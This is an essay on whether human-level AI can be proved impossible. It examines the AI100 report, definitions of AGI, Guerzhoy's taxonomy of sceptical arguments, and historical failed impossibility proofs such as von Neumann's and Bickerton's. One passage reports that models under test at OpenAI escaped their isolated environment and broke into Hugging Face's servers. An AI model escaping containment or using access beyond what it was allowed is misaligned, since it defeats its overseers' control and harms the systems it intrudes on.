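# Can human-level AI be proved impossible in advance, and what would count as proof?

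## The claim that human-level AI belongs to science fiction

Human-level AI is a machine that does the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have pursued it since the mid-twentieth century, and others have predicted their failure for just as long. Most doubters have meant that the work is hard and will take a long time, but a few claim that no machine, or no machine of a given kind, can ever do it. People who make this impossibility claim often add that the fear of such machines comes from novels and films.

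One well-known version of this claim came from AI researchers. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project that asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the field and its effects on society. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), by the seventeen experts who wrote the project's first report, dismissed the frightening AI of films and novels as fiction. It said that in real life "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible."

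That sentence makes two claims, and the second is much stronger. The first, that no such robots are on the horizon, is a forecast, and a fairly ordinary one for a report about a typical North American city up to 2030. The second, that they are probably not possible, has no time limit, and the overview gives no reason for it before moving on to cars, schools and hospitals. The wording also doesn't cover all human-level AI. A program that did every kind of office and laboratory work from inside a data centre would be human-level AI, but nobody would call it a race of robots. Press coverage repeated the reassurance. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* contrasted the report with the science-fiction theme of robots that turn on their makers, and repeated another outlet's line that AI posed no "imminent threat to humanity", which is a much weaker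 claim than impossibility.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the sentence in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He complained that the report offered no argument or evidence, and asked what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain". He guessed that the motive was tribalism, with researchers uniting to defend their field against what they saw as attacks.

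Russell is right that the panel gave no argument, but he probably reads too much into its claim, since he drops the word "probably" and turns superhuman robots into human-level AI generally. At least one of the seventeen authors did not believe that human-level AI is impossible. In an essay on the future of robotics and AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that "of course this is possible in principle", and that he would never have gone into the field if he had thought otherwise. He only suspected that people might not be clever enough to work out how, and that success was very far off. The panel's sentence therefore looks more like a loose attempt to calm the public than a thesis it had worked out. Russell's question about atoms still stands. Anyone who wants to show that human-level AI is impossible has to give an argument that covers every machine physics permits, or else say which machines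 they mean.

AI100's third report, published in November 2026, has a different tone. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its twelve main findings. None is that superhuman machines are impossible, and one is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) connects that finding with an incident in July 2026, when models being tested at the AI company OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. The report's panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, also admitted that the previous panel, which wrote *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), had not foreseen ChatGPT. This suggests that "science fiction" is a poor test of what can exist, because people use the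 term for whatever they find hard to picture at the time. It is not a retraction, though, since a break-in by software does not show that a superhuman machine can exist.

### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Arguments that machines cannot think are older than the field of AI. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, listed nine objections to thinking machines in his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and answered each. One came from mathematical logic, and another from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, traces the habit of compiling such objections back to Turing's paper, and notes that Turing answered partly by predicting that a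 machine would pass his conversational test by the year 2000. That prediction could not refute anyone until it came true, so his replies to the individual objections matter more. Several of those objections are still in use.

Those who now make the claim, unlike the 2016 panel, give arguments for it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence comes from a complex system that nobody can model adequately. They offer this in answer to what they regard as wild talk of mankind building the tools of its own destruction. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they present as a proof that no feasible process of learning from data can yield AGI. The physicist Roger Penrose uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what formal systems of arithmetic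 cannot prove, to argue that an ordinary computer could not carry out all of human thought. The computer scientist Peter Denning argues informally, from evidence and judgement, and does not claim a theorem.

Their opponents fall into two groups. Some hold that human-level AI is possible but that nobody has built it yet, and they disagree widely about when it will arrive. Brooks thinks it is very far off. James Landay, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, predicted in Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* that there would be no AGI that year, but his forecast doesn't address whether AGI is possible. At the other extreme, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s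 most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The second group holds that human-level AI already exists. They disagree with people like Landay largely about what counts as "general", but if they are right, the claim that human-level AI is impossible is false, since a single example is enough to refute it.

Whether human-level AI can be proved impossible in advance matters because the answer affects which precautions people need. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced late in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", and that the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Christiano also thinks developers should probably slow down now. If a proof of impossibility held, such precautions would be pointless. Precautions against lesser systems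 would still be useful, since a program can break into a server without matching people at everything. But if the proof were flawed, people who relied on it would have given up protection they turned out to need. Russell had this in mind when he wrote that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity".

### The ideas behind the arguments

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that someone can follow without using judgement. Adding two long numbers column by column from the right, with a carry, is an algorithm. In 1936 Turing reduced the idea to a minimal imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For each symbol and internal state, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, a machine that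 adds one to a binary number begins at the last digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it leaves 1100 (twelve).

With a longer table and enough tape, a Turing machine can do whatever a laptop does, only more slowly. In Landgrebe and Smith's version, the Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that an idealised human could compute by a mechanical procedure. The thesis can't be proved in the way an ordinary theorem can, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but few people doubt it. Any limit on what Turing machines can compute also applies to every ordinary computer, and therefore to every language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text a piece at a time.

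The standard example of such a limit is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If someone had a program H that always got this right, a programmer could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. A problem like this is called uncomputable, which means that no Turing machine can solve it, however long it runs. The result rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a machine that gets a million particular cases right, and many cases are easy.

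Intractable problems are different because algorithms for them exist but take too long. One example is finding out whether some of the numbers 3, 5, 8, 14 and 21 add up to exactly 30. There are 32 selections to try, and 3 + 5 + 8 + 14 works. Each further number doubles the count, so 100 numbers give about 10<sup>30</sup> selections, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods exist, but in the worst cases the running time of every known method still grows too fast to be practical for long lists.

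Checking a proposed selection, on the other hand, takes one quick sum. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a quick check can confirm a "yes", and P is the class that an algorithm can solve quickly from scratch. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The selection problem is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and so that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy points out that intractability arguments against language models rest on this conjecture or close relatives of it, and that a result about the worst case need not hold for the average case.

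A language model acquires its rules through training, which adjusts a huge number of internal values until the output fits a stock of examples, rather than from people writing them by hand. Whether the examples are enough depends on what is already known about the rule to be learned. Suppose a hidden rule turns the answers to thirty yes-or-no questions about a patient into a diagnosis. If the rule is known to depend on just one question, a handful of well-chosen patients is enough to identify that question. But there are over a billion possible patterns of answers, and if the rule could be anything, the patterns already seen give no information about the others. An ability is learnable when a machine can acquire it from a feasible number of examples with feasible computation.

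Good results on the training examples also have to carry over to new cases. Landgrebe and Smith state the usual condition for this, that the old and new cases come from the same fixed distribution. Otherwise, the average error in training is not a sound guide to later error. For example, a model trained to diagnose adults may do badly with children.

Someone might still find another way to write a program for an unlearnable ability, but no program can give a computer an uncomputable one. The two limits are easy to confuse. When Guerzhoy sorted the well-known arguments against language models, surprisingly many were about learnability, including some that sounded like claims about what computers can do at all.

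The last idea, physicalism, comes from philosophy. It is the view that physical processes do everything a mind does. An anaesthetic is a chemical that switches off thought, and a physicalist expects the rest of mental life to depend just as completely on the brain's physics and chemistry. For a physicalist, then, the brain is a physical system that already does human intellectual work, which raises the question of why a system made of different parts could not do it too.

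Physicalism alone, however, does not settle whether human-level AI is possible. On Guerzhoy's account, Penrose allows that human thought may be some form of computation and denies only that a Turing machine could do it. Landgrebe and Smith call their position a version of strict materialism, but say that nobody can obtain the model of the brain that a computer would have to run. Arguing by simulation from "the brain is physical" to "a computer could do the same" requires a further premise, that a computer can simulate any finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind for quantum computers. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that it is an unproved conjecture about physics, though the conjecture that P and NP differ is also unproved.

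## Stating exactly what is said to be impossible

The claim "machines will never match us" is too vague to check. It leaves open which machines, what they would have to match, how well, and what sort of obstacle would stop them. People who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about the claim if they fill these gaps differently. An author can also fill them one way in the argument and another way in the conclusion, so a reader should fill them in before looking at any proof.

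### Machines, abilities, levels and obstacles

"Machines" can mean language models, all systems that learn from data, all computers or all artefacts, and each group contains the one before it. A proof about one group covers everything inside it but nothing outside it. If language models can't do something because they learn only from text, a system that also learns from cameras and experiments might still do it. Penrose's argument is about ordinary computers rather than all artefacts, so it wouldn't rule out a device that used whatever non-computable physics he thinks the brain uses.

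"Match" can refer to what a machine does, to whether it understands what it is doing, or to whether it is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all. Observers can test behaviour but have no agreed test for understanding or consciousness. Those two also matter less to whether people should be afraid, because a program that designs a pathogen is just as dangerous if it experiences nothing.

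The required level varies most. The Turing test, in which a judge decides from a text conversation whether the other party is a person, is a fairly low bar. Johnson reports in an article for the University of California that judges in a March 2025 test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human.

Other definitions concern work. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a lower standard, common in surveys of experts, that a machine do most professions as well as a typical person, and a higher one, that it equal the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The Forecasting Research Institute's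 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines its standard more exactly. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A machine that did all this at six times the cost would fail the definition but would still be strong evidence against the claim that human-level AI is impossible. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

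Some researchers define the level by mental abilities instead. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) uses the abilities that well-educated people often have, excluding physical skills and specialised professional know-how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing the machine, under the same conditions, with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system could match that sample without being competent in a specialised profession such as patent law.

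The most demanding level is perfect emulation of a particular person, in which the machine responds to everything exactly as she would. A proof that this is impossible would not show that a machine couldn't replace her at work, because it could do her job without having her memories.

"Cannot" is just as ambiguous. A thing is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself, as "the largest whole number" does, and physically impossible if it would break a law of nature, as a signal faster than light would. It is computationally impossible if it is uncomputable or intractable. It is practically impossible if nobody has the knowledge, money or equipment to do it, which can change. Brooks's suspicion that people may not be clever enough to build human-level AI concerns practical impossibility. Adding a date turns the claim into a forecast, like the AI100 panel's remark about what was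 "on the horizon".

### Guerzhoy's taxonomy

Guerzhoy classifies arguments that language models cannot produce human-level language, and divides the computational obstacles more finely. He suggests that "human-level" could mean passing a stricter Turing test, in which people cannot tell the machine's language from a person's in any context, including live conversation, even when experts check its knowledge and reasoning. He admits that some sceptics would reject this standard.

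His first type of argument is that human-level language is uncomputable. He includes the direct form of Penrose's argument and Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine in this type. The second type is that human-level language is intractable. His example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem, the problem of working out what an event leaves unchanged without going through everything one knows.

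The third type of claim is that a fast enough program exists but a language model could not learn it. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof, the Ingenia theorem, is of this type. Guerzhoy also puts the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument in this group. LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave. Large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so Guerzhoy thinks the real doubt is whether training on text would ever produce a world model.

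In the fourth type, the ability is not representable, meaning that no training could give it to a model of that design. The clearest case is the n-gram model, an older kind of program that predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. It can't add numbers of any length, because when the numbers are long enough, some of the digits it needs are too far back for it to use. Guerzhoy interprets the criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots" as a comparison with n-gram models, and so as an argument of this type.

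In the last type of argument, expecting a computer to produce human language is a category error, because producing it is not a computational process at all. Guerzhoy classifies such arguments but finds them hard to state mathematically.

Arguments from uncomputability and intractability apply to every ordinary computer, while arguments about what language models can learn or represent don't rule out building human-level AI some other way.

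One paper can contain more than one type of argument. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals". They concluded from its wrong answers that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning, and suggests that the success of the next model, GPT-3, may have refuted it. Bender and Koller also wrote that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Guerzhoy classes that as a category-error argument, which correct answers to arithmetic problems could not refute.

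Guerzhoy also distinguishes the claim that human-level language is uncomputable or intractable, which needs a proof, from the claim that it may be, which is a conjecture or an intuition and needs none. He puts Fodor's argument in the second group because nobody claims that people always solve the frame problem exactly, so a machine may not have to either. The second kind of claim is easier to defend but supports much weaker conclusions. "Human-level AI may be uncomputable" is compatible with somebody building it next year, so it can't justify dropping a precaution on the ground that the danger will never arise.

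### Splitting one sentence into six claims

The sentence "machines will never match human intelligence" can mean at least six different things. In the table, "the standard" means the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison with 90th-percentile professionals, without its cost limit.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No machine will meet the standard before 2100. | Forecast | One machine that meets it in time. A proof that such a machine is possible would not be enough. |
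| No language model can learn to meet the standard from a feasible amount of data. | Unlearnable | A trained model that meets it, or a theorem that the available data and computing power are enough to learn it. |
| No computer can meet the standard in a usable time. | Intractable | Any program that meets it at a usable speed, even one that people wrote by hand, or a theorem that a fast enough algorithm exists. |
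| No computer can meet the standard, however long it runs. | Uncomputable | Any program that meets it, however slowly, or a proof from established physics that a Turing machine can simulate the brains of the best professionals. |
| No artefact of any kind can meet the standard. | Physically impossible | Any artefact that meets it, whether or not it is a computer, or a proof from established physics that one could exist. |
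| No machine can understand what it does, even if it does everything perfectly. | Category error | No performance. Refuting it would take an accepted account of understanding that some machine satisfies. |

One language model that met the standard before 2100 would refute every claim in the table except the last. A proof that no artefact could meet the standard would also rule out every computer and language model. Guerzhoy thinks that if people ever build a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that it is possible.

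### Whether "general" means anything without a list of tasks

Filling in the gaps may be more than a matter of tidiness. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is not false but undefined until somebody states the range of tasks. He replaces it with the expression AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Here A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ gives the share of each task in the mix, Π is the scoring rule, and B is a budget of computing, memory, examples, time and tools. A system counts as AGI if it meets nine conditions relative to all of these. The condition for breadth is

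P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is a task drawn at random from the mix. In words, the system must score at least θ on all but a fraction δ of the tasks. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 5%, it has to score 0.8 or better on at least 95% of them.

One system can therefore qualify under one mix of tasks and fail under another. Majumdar proves this by choosing a task that the system does well and one that it does badly, then comparing a mix made up only of the first with a mix made up only of the second. The proof is rather trivial, since nobody would call either mix a test of general ability. Another of his theorems concerns small changes to the mix. Suppose a system may fail 5% of the time, and someone replaces 6% of the mix with a task that it always fails. It now fails at least 6% of the time and no longer qualifies. Majumdar calls such changes "arbitrarily small", but his proof works only for changes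 larger than the permitted failure rate, and a system that fails much less often than permitted would still qualify after smaller ones.

He rejects "human-level" as a definition for similar reasons. People differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, there is no standard set of tasks, and people are bad at large-scale arithmetic that machines do easily. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that any definition focused only on humanity is general. These objections are fair when the term is used loosely, as in forecasts of AGI that never specify the tasks. They have less force against the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which specifies the occupations, the people for comparison, the share of tasks and the cost.

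Majumdar's argument doesn't help show that human-level AI is impossible. If "this system is AGI" is undefined unless a range of tasks is specified, then so is "no system can ever be AGI". He also argues that no algorithm can correctly decide, given the description of any system, whether that system meets his conditions, but his proof assumes that at least one possible system does.

### Whether human-level AI already exists

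In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to linguistics and data science. They argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and required breadth across subjects and real depth in each. By Johnson's account, they did not require perfection, mastery of everything, humanlike thinking or superhuman ability, since no person has all of these. They described three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two, and that few people reach the third.

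Some critics replied that the four had lowered the level. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus hold in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores don't establish it, partly because developers can train models for the tests. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objected that the definition shifts. It begins with what humans can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks need a body, the four dismiss this as a bias towards humans. Chen and his colleagues could partly answer by pointing to the word "almost", but that word doesn't specify which tasks they may leave out, and they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

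Others defined the ability in question by what produces the behaviour rather than by the behaviour itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing under the Daily Nous post, pointed out that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer to every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, would say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. Maudlin's example shows that giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent. But the table would still give those answers, so the objection does not affect claims about what machines can do.

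Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, sets a much harder condition. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but asks for evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. A machine whose makers knew how it worked seems unlikely to meet this condition, whatever it achieved. People might also fail to meet it if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain, although Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from people.

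The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) gives what is probably the most sensible answer to the question in the comment's title, which is that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities, so machines have it in one sense and lack it in another. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, likewise finds that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions and still lack essential faculties by others. Part of the trouble is that people confuse how general a system is with how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas regards even the first large language models, which could barely write, as general.

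After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Huang had been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said then that AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

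## Choosing the standard of proof

Once readers know which claim an author is making, they can decide how strong an argument to require. A convincing informal case can be enough, since scientists rightly call many things impossible without a mathematical proof. If the claim is about real machines, a theorem is never enough on its own, and a famous impossibility proof has failed even though its mathematics was correct.

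### Why a theorem needs a bridging premise

In the late 1980s, computer scientists argued bitterly about program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had written that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text alone. The philosopher James Fetzer answered in *Program verification* (1988) that this confuses algorithms with running programs. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and a completely reliable guarantee of its performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

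In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the right answer is about 1.33382. A program that relied on the chip's division would have produced the same error, even if someone had carefully proved the program correct.

Fetzer's article caused an outcry. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, critics protested that he had misrepresented the field, which they said had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He reports that three of Fetzer's critics argued that the gap between mathematics and machine becomes very small if the proof goes down to individual logic gates. They said that denying any link between a physical gate and its mathematical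 description would mean denying that physical science is possible.

Barwise thought both sides had a point. A theorem is about a mathematical model, and it holds for the real thing only as far as the model fits. Usually no one can prove that the model fits, but experiments, or knowledge of how the thing was built, can give people very good reasons for confidence. Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it models. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides were perhaps closer than their tone suggested.

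An argument from a theorem to the impossibility of human-level AI has the same gap. The theorem is that no object meeting one formal definition can have an ability that meets another. To reach a conclusion about machines, the author must also assume that every machine of the relevant kind fits the first definition, and that human intellectual work requires the ability in the second. Together these assumptions form the bridging premise, which is needed to apply a theorem about formal objects to real machines or people.

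The claim that a mathematical model matches the real thing is harder to support here than in Fetzer's case. Engineers who doubt that a chip matches its design can test the chip, but nobody can test machines that don't exist yet. The part of the claim about machines is still sometimes fairly safe, since few people doubt that Turing machines capture what ordinary computers can do. The part about human work is usually weaker. It needs evidence about what people do when they diagnose a patient or write a contract, and how well they do it, which mathematics can't provide.

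### What repeated failure can show

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that one counterexample can refute a universal statement, but no number of confirming cases can verify it. "No machine can do the full range of human intellectual work" is a universal statement, because it covers every machine that anyone could ever build. One machine that did the work would refute it, but a thousand failures would not verify it, because the next machine might succeed. Two of the computer scientists in the Fetzer dispute, John Dobson and Brian Randell, said much the same about a correct program. In a passage Barwise quotes, they wrote that the hypothesis that it will run correctly "can never be proven, only falsified".

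The asymmetry is reversed for the opposite claim, that some machine can do the work. One successful machine would verify it, but no failure could refute it, because a believer can always say that the next machine will succeed. Popper thought purely existential claims like this were unscientific because no observation could count against them. Adding a time limit changes that, since "some machine will do it before 2100" can turn out false, as can "no machine will do it before 2100".

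Past failures should still count as some evidence if able people have tried hard and in many different ways. Most scientists are, reasonably, less strict than Popper, who denied that any amount of evidence could make a universal law probable. How much the failures count depends on whether the attempts resemble the ones still to come. The failures of programs written in 1970 are weak evidence about machines with vastly more computing power and a different way of acquiring their rules. Even a complete record of failure would show only that nobody had built human-level AI, which doesn't prove it impossible.

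### Impossible by physics and impossible by proof

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining certain kinds of submission, including machines that were supposed to run forever without a source of energy and methods for dividing an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Geometers had been looking for such a method since antiquity. Nobody had proved either impossible at the time, but both turned out to be, for very different reasons.

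A typical perpetual motion machine is a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on the side that is going down, so the weights there have more leverage, and the inventor expects them to keep the wheel turning. But there are fewer weights on that side at any moment, and the two effects cancel out. An inspector doesn't need to work this out for each new design, because after a full turn every weight is back at its starting height and gravity has added no energy overall. Friction has removed some, so the wheel must slow down and stop.

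That argument depends on the conservation of energy, which physicists worked out in the 1840s. Conservation is an empirical law rather than a mathematical theorem, so a working perpetual motion machine could in principle refute it. Popper gave the absence of such machines as an example of how a law of nature amounts to a prohibition. People trust the law because physicists have tested it in chemistry, electricity, heat and nuclear reactions, and an exception in a mechanical device would cast doubt on results in all of them. This case is informal in the sense that matters here, and it is about as strong as a case for any claim about the physical world can be. The claim that human-level AI is impossible has no such support so far, because nobody has a comparably tested theory of how much intelligence a physical device can have.

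Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. No new discovery about rulers will change this, because the theorem is about ideal lines and circles and a fixed list of permitted steps. The result also depends on that list, since Greek geometers already knew how to trisect any angle using a ruler with two marks. Someone told only that "trisecting an angle is impossible" would therefore be misled about what a draughtsman can do.

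The halting problem belongs with Wantzel's theorem because it concerns Turing machines, which are formal objects, so a proof can rule out a general solution. Applying the result to a real computer takes some care, because a Turing machine has an unlimited tape and a laptop has limited memory. A device with limited memory has only so many possible states, and if it returns to an earlier one without new input, it will repeat the same loop forever. A second, larger machine could therefore determine whether a program halts by running it until it stopped or repeated a state. But even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A general solution for real computers is therefore still impractical, because it would take too long rather than because the problem is uncomputable.

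### Von Neumann's theorem against hidden variables

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a theorem about quantum mechanics, the theory of matter on the scale of atoms. The theory generally predicts only probabilities. Electrons prepared in exactly the same way can give different results when measured. Several physicists suspected that each electron had further properties, called hidden variables, that fixed its result in advance. Von Neumann concluded that this was impossible unless quantum mechanics was false.

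In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) go through von Neumann's argument. It has four assumptions, and the mathematics that follows from them is sound. The problem is the assumption that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This is trivial for quantities that physicists can measure together, but von Neumann also assumed it for quantities that they can't. He applied it to ordinary collections of electrons and also to hypothetical ones in which every electron had the same hidden variables.

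A standard example shows what goes wrong. The spin of an electron, measured along any direction, comes out as +1 or −1 in suitable units. Let X and Y be the spins along two directions at right angles, and D the spin along the direction halfway between them. In quantum mechanics

X + Y = √2 × D,

so a measurement of the sum gives about +1.41 or −1.41. Now suppose that hidden variables fix X and Y for a single electron. Each is +1 or −1, so adding them gives −2, 0 or 2, and never 1.41. An electron with fixed values therefore always breaks von Neumann's rule. But a large collection can still obey it on average. If physicists prepare electrons so that D is always +1, then X comes out as +1 about 85% of the time and as −1 about 15% of the time, an average of 0.71. The average for Y is the same, and the two add up to 1.41, as they should.

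Quantum mechanics requires the rule to hold for such collections but gives no reason to expect it to hold for single electrons with fixed values. By requiring it there too, von Neumann had ruled out hidden variables from the start. The physicist and philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935, writing that the impossibility of further distinguishing features "is precisely the claim to be proven" and that the proof was therefore circular. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored her for nearly thirty years and kept citing the theorem. The physicist John Bell independently found the same fault in 1966. David Bohm had already published a counterexample in 1952, a hidden-variable theory that gave the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

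Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks dispute that von Neumann blundered. On their reading, as Mermin and Schack describe it, the rule defines what it means to add quantities that nobody can measure together, so it can't be a false assumption. Mermin and Schack reply, it seems rightly, that another of the four assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule is a real restriction. The dispute makes little difference to whether hidden variables are possible, because Bohm's theory exists on either reading.

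Hermann also said that we can't settle whether future research in physics will allow more exact predictions by asking whether the existing mathematics could represent them. The mathematics had worked well so far, but that was no reason to think that undiscovered laws would have the same structure. The same objection applies to a proof about all machines that learn in a certain formally defined way, since future machines may not learn that way.

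Bell also showed how to repair an impossibility argument. His best-known theorem, from 1964, covers only local theories, in which nothing done to one particle can instantly affect a distant one. It shows that, given a few further assumptions, no local theory of hidden variables can match certain predictions of quantum mechanics. Experiments later confirmed those predictions. Bell's conclusion is narrower than von Neumann's and much better supported.

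### Bickerton's calculation

An argument can also look like a proof because it has numbers in it. In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a retired professor of chemistry, tried to show that nobody could send a projectile to the Moon. Darling quotes his calculation in *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)*. A projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles a second to escape the Earth's gravity, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", contains less than 1,500 calories per gram. Bickerton concluded that the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even if it carries nothing, and that the idea "appears basically impossible".

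Bickerton's figures are correct, but his argument falsely assumes, without saying so, that the explosive itself has to escape the Earth's gravity. A rocket burns its fuel near the Earth and leaves the burnt gases behind, so only the payload has to reach 7 miles a second. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke refuted the argument in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) excerpts at length. If nitroglycerine has a tenth of the necessary energy, Clarke wrote, then it takes at least ten pounds of it to launch one pound of payload. He added that violence was the wrong thing to look for in a fuel, because kerosene and liquid oxygen together hold much more energy for their weight than nitroglycerine.

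Ten pounds is a minimum, since a rocket also has to accelerate the fuel that it hasn't burnt yet. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of space flight, had published the necessary equation in 1903:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e<sup>v/u</sup>.

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust and e is about 2.718. If all the energy of nitroglycerine went into the exhaust, v/u would be the square root of 15,180 ÷ 1,500, or about 3.18, and the ratio of masses would be about 24. Each gram that escaped would need some 23 grams of explosive. A real rocket needs much more, because of air resistance, wasted heat and the weight of its tanks. The Soviet probe Lunik II took several hundred tons of fuel to deliver half a ton to the Moon in 1959, something Bickerton had said was impossible.

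He could have found his mistake by reading Goddard (1919), which contains rocket calculations and test results that the American physicist Robert Goddard had submitted to the Smithsonian Institution in December 1916. Even after the argument had been refuted, *Random Notes*, a column in a New Zealand newspaper, was still repeating the figure of 15,000 calories in 1935, citing unnamed experts.

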